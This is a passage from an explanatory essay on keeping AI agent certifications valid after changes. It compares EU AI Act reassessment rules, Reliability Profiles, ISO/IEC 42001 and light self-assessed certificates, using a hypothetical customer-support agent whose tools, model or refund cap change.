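The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change made after the system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. A provider can therefore avoid reassessment for some changes by planning them in the original assessment. For example, that assessment might cover monthly updates to a system that continues to learn, within limits the provider specified and tested.

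Hsu and colleagues' example profiles are valid for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. A profile ordinarily becomes void if the agent enters a new domain, gains a more consequential kind of action or loses a critical control. A new model or harness also voids it if the change can alter the tested behaviour. Smaller changes may need only partial retesting.

Suppose the support agent is high-risk because it helps decide who gets credit, and also has a Reliability Profile. The table shows how the rules apply to three changes. The EU column is a judgement, because no court or regulator has ruled on these cases.

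| Change | EU assessment | Reliability Profile | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seventh tool, `track_parcel`, reads the courier's tracking page | Probably still valid | Partial retest, since the agent already has permission to read | No direct effect |
| A seventh tool, `run_script`, uses an administrator's login | Probably needs repeating, because it affects cybersecurity | Void, because it adds a more consequential kind of action | No direct effect, though the firm may have broken its change procedure |
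| A new model uses the same six tools | Needs repeating if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | Ordinarily void, because tested behaviour can change | No direct effect |

`track_parcel` and `run_script` each add one row to the capability map, but only `run_script` lets the agent change its own access. The new model adds no row. A rule that required a review only when the number of tools changed would require one for either tool, but not for the new model.

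AIUC recommends a broader list of reassessment triggers, including new transaction limits, approval thresholds, data sources and customer groups, as well as new models and tools. If the firm raises the refund cap from £200 to £500, the agent and its tools stay the same, but one wrongful refund can cost more than twice as much. AIUC prefers targeted reassessment where the firm can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. After raising the cap, the firm might repeat the refund tests but not those on customer data.

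A rule that voids a profile after a change works only if somebody notices the change, so it fails if nobody knows that `run_script` exists. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which a profile lapses automatically after a set number of days unless the firm renews it using fresh information. With a 30-day limit, a profile that omits the forgotten tool could stay valid for at most 30 days, provided the renewal included a new search for tools. If the firm only re-signed the old list, the profile could stay in force indefinitely.

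Notice that a result has lapsed also has to reach the people and systems that rely on it. Hsu and colleagues describe a payments agent whose credential refers to its profile, so that the payments platform can check what the agent may do. When the supplier releases a new model, the bank suspends the profile until somebody retests the agent. A payment service could likewise refuse refunds from a support agent whose profile had lapsed. Under most present arrangements, buyers would have to check for themselves whether a result had lapsed.

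The problem grows when agents share a platform. BNY, an American bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. Hsu and colleagues suggest giving such a platform its own profile, which sets a limit on what any agent built there can do. If one agent exceeds that limit, the platform's profile becomes void, along with every profile that depends on it. This inconveniences the owners of the other agents, but is justified because the same broken control may have been containing all of them.

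### Are light certificates still useful?

Even an unaudited questionnaire can help buyers. A small shop can't afford to send an engineer to every supplier, but it can compare their answers to a standard set of questions before it buys anything. The seller also has to commit itself in public, so if it states that every refund above £100 needs approval, a customer who finds otherwise can point to the statement. CSA sensibly suggests that buyers use registry listings to identify areas that need further review.

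Cost is another argument for asserted profiles. Hsu and colleagues want them to be cheap enough for an institution to cover all its agents, with independent tests for the riskier ones. If a firm has 400 agents and can afford independent tests for ten, rough profiles of all 400 will help it choose the ten. Requiring independent tests for every agent might leave most of them with no documentation.

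Certificates may also become a condition of access. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, consider agents that operate inside a user's account on a third-party platform. If the platform can refuse every agent, developers have less reason to invest in good ones, but if it must admit every agent, it may bear the losses unsafe ones cause. They propose that platforms must admit agents certified against verifiable requirements, such as revocability, data minimisation and respect for rate limits. In their simulations, this rule produces smaller losses than either extreme. The simulations illustrate a theoretical model and do not estimate a real market. The benefit also depends on somebody being able to verify the requirements, because a certificate based on self-assessment would give careless developers the same protected access.

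Edelman's study of trust seals raised an objection that also applies to light certificates. A careless seller can fill in a questionnaire as easily as a careful one, and may want the badge more. The TRUSTe results don't prove that the same will happen with agents, but nobody seems to have shown that present AI badges go more often to good sellers than to bad ones.

The questionnaire's answers are therefore more useful to a buyer than the badge. She can ask the seller to demonstrate one or two of them, starting with the one that would do her the most harm if false. That may be enough for an agent that only drafts replies for staff to check and send. If the agent holds a payment key and emails customers without approval, she should also require tests of the exact version and configuration she will run, and agree in the contract which changes require retesting.
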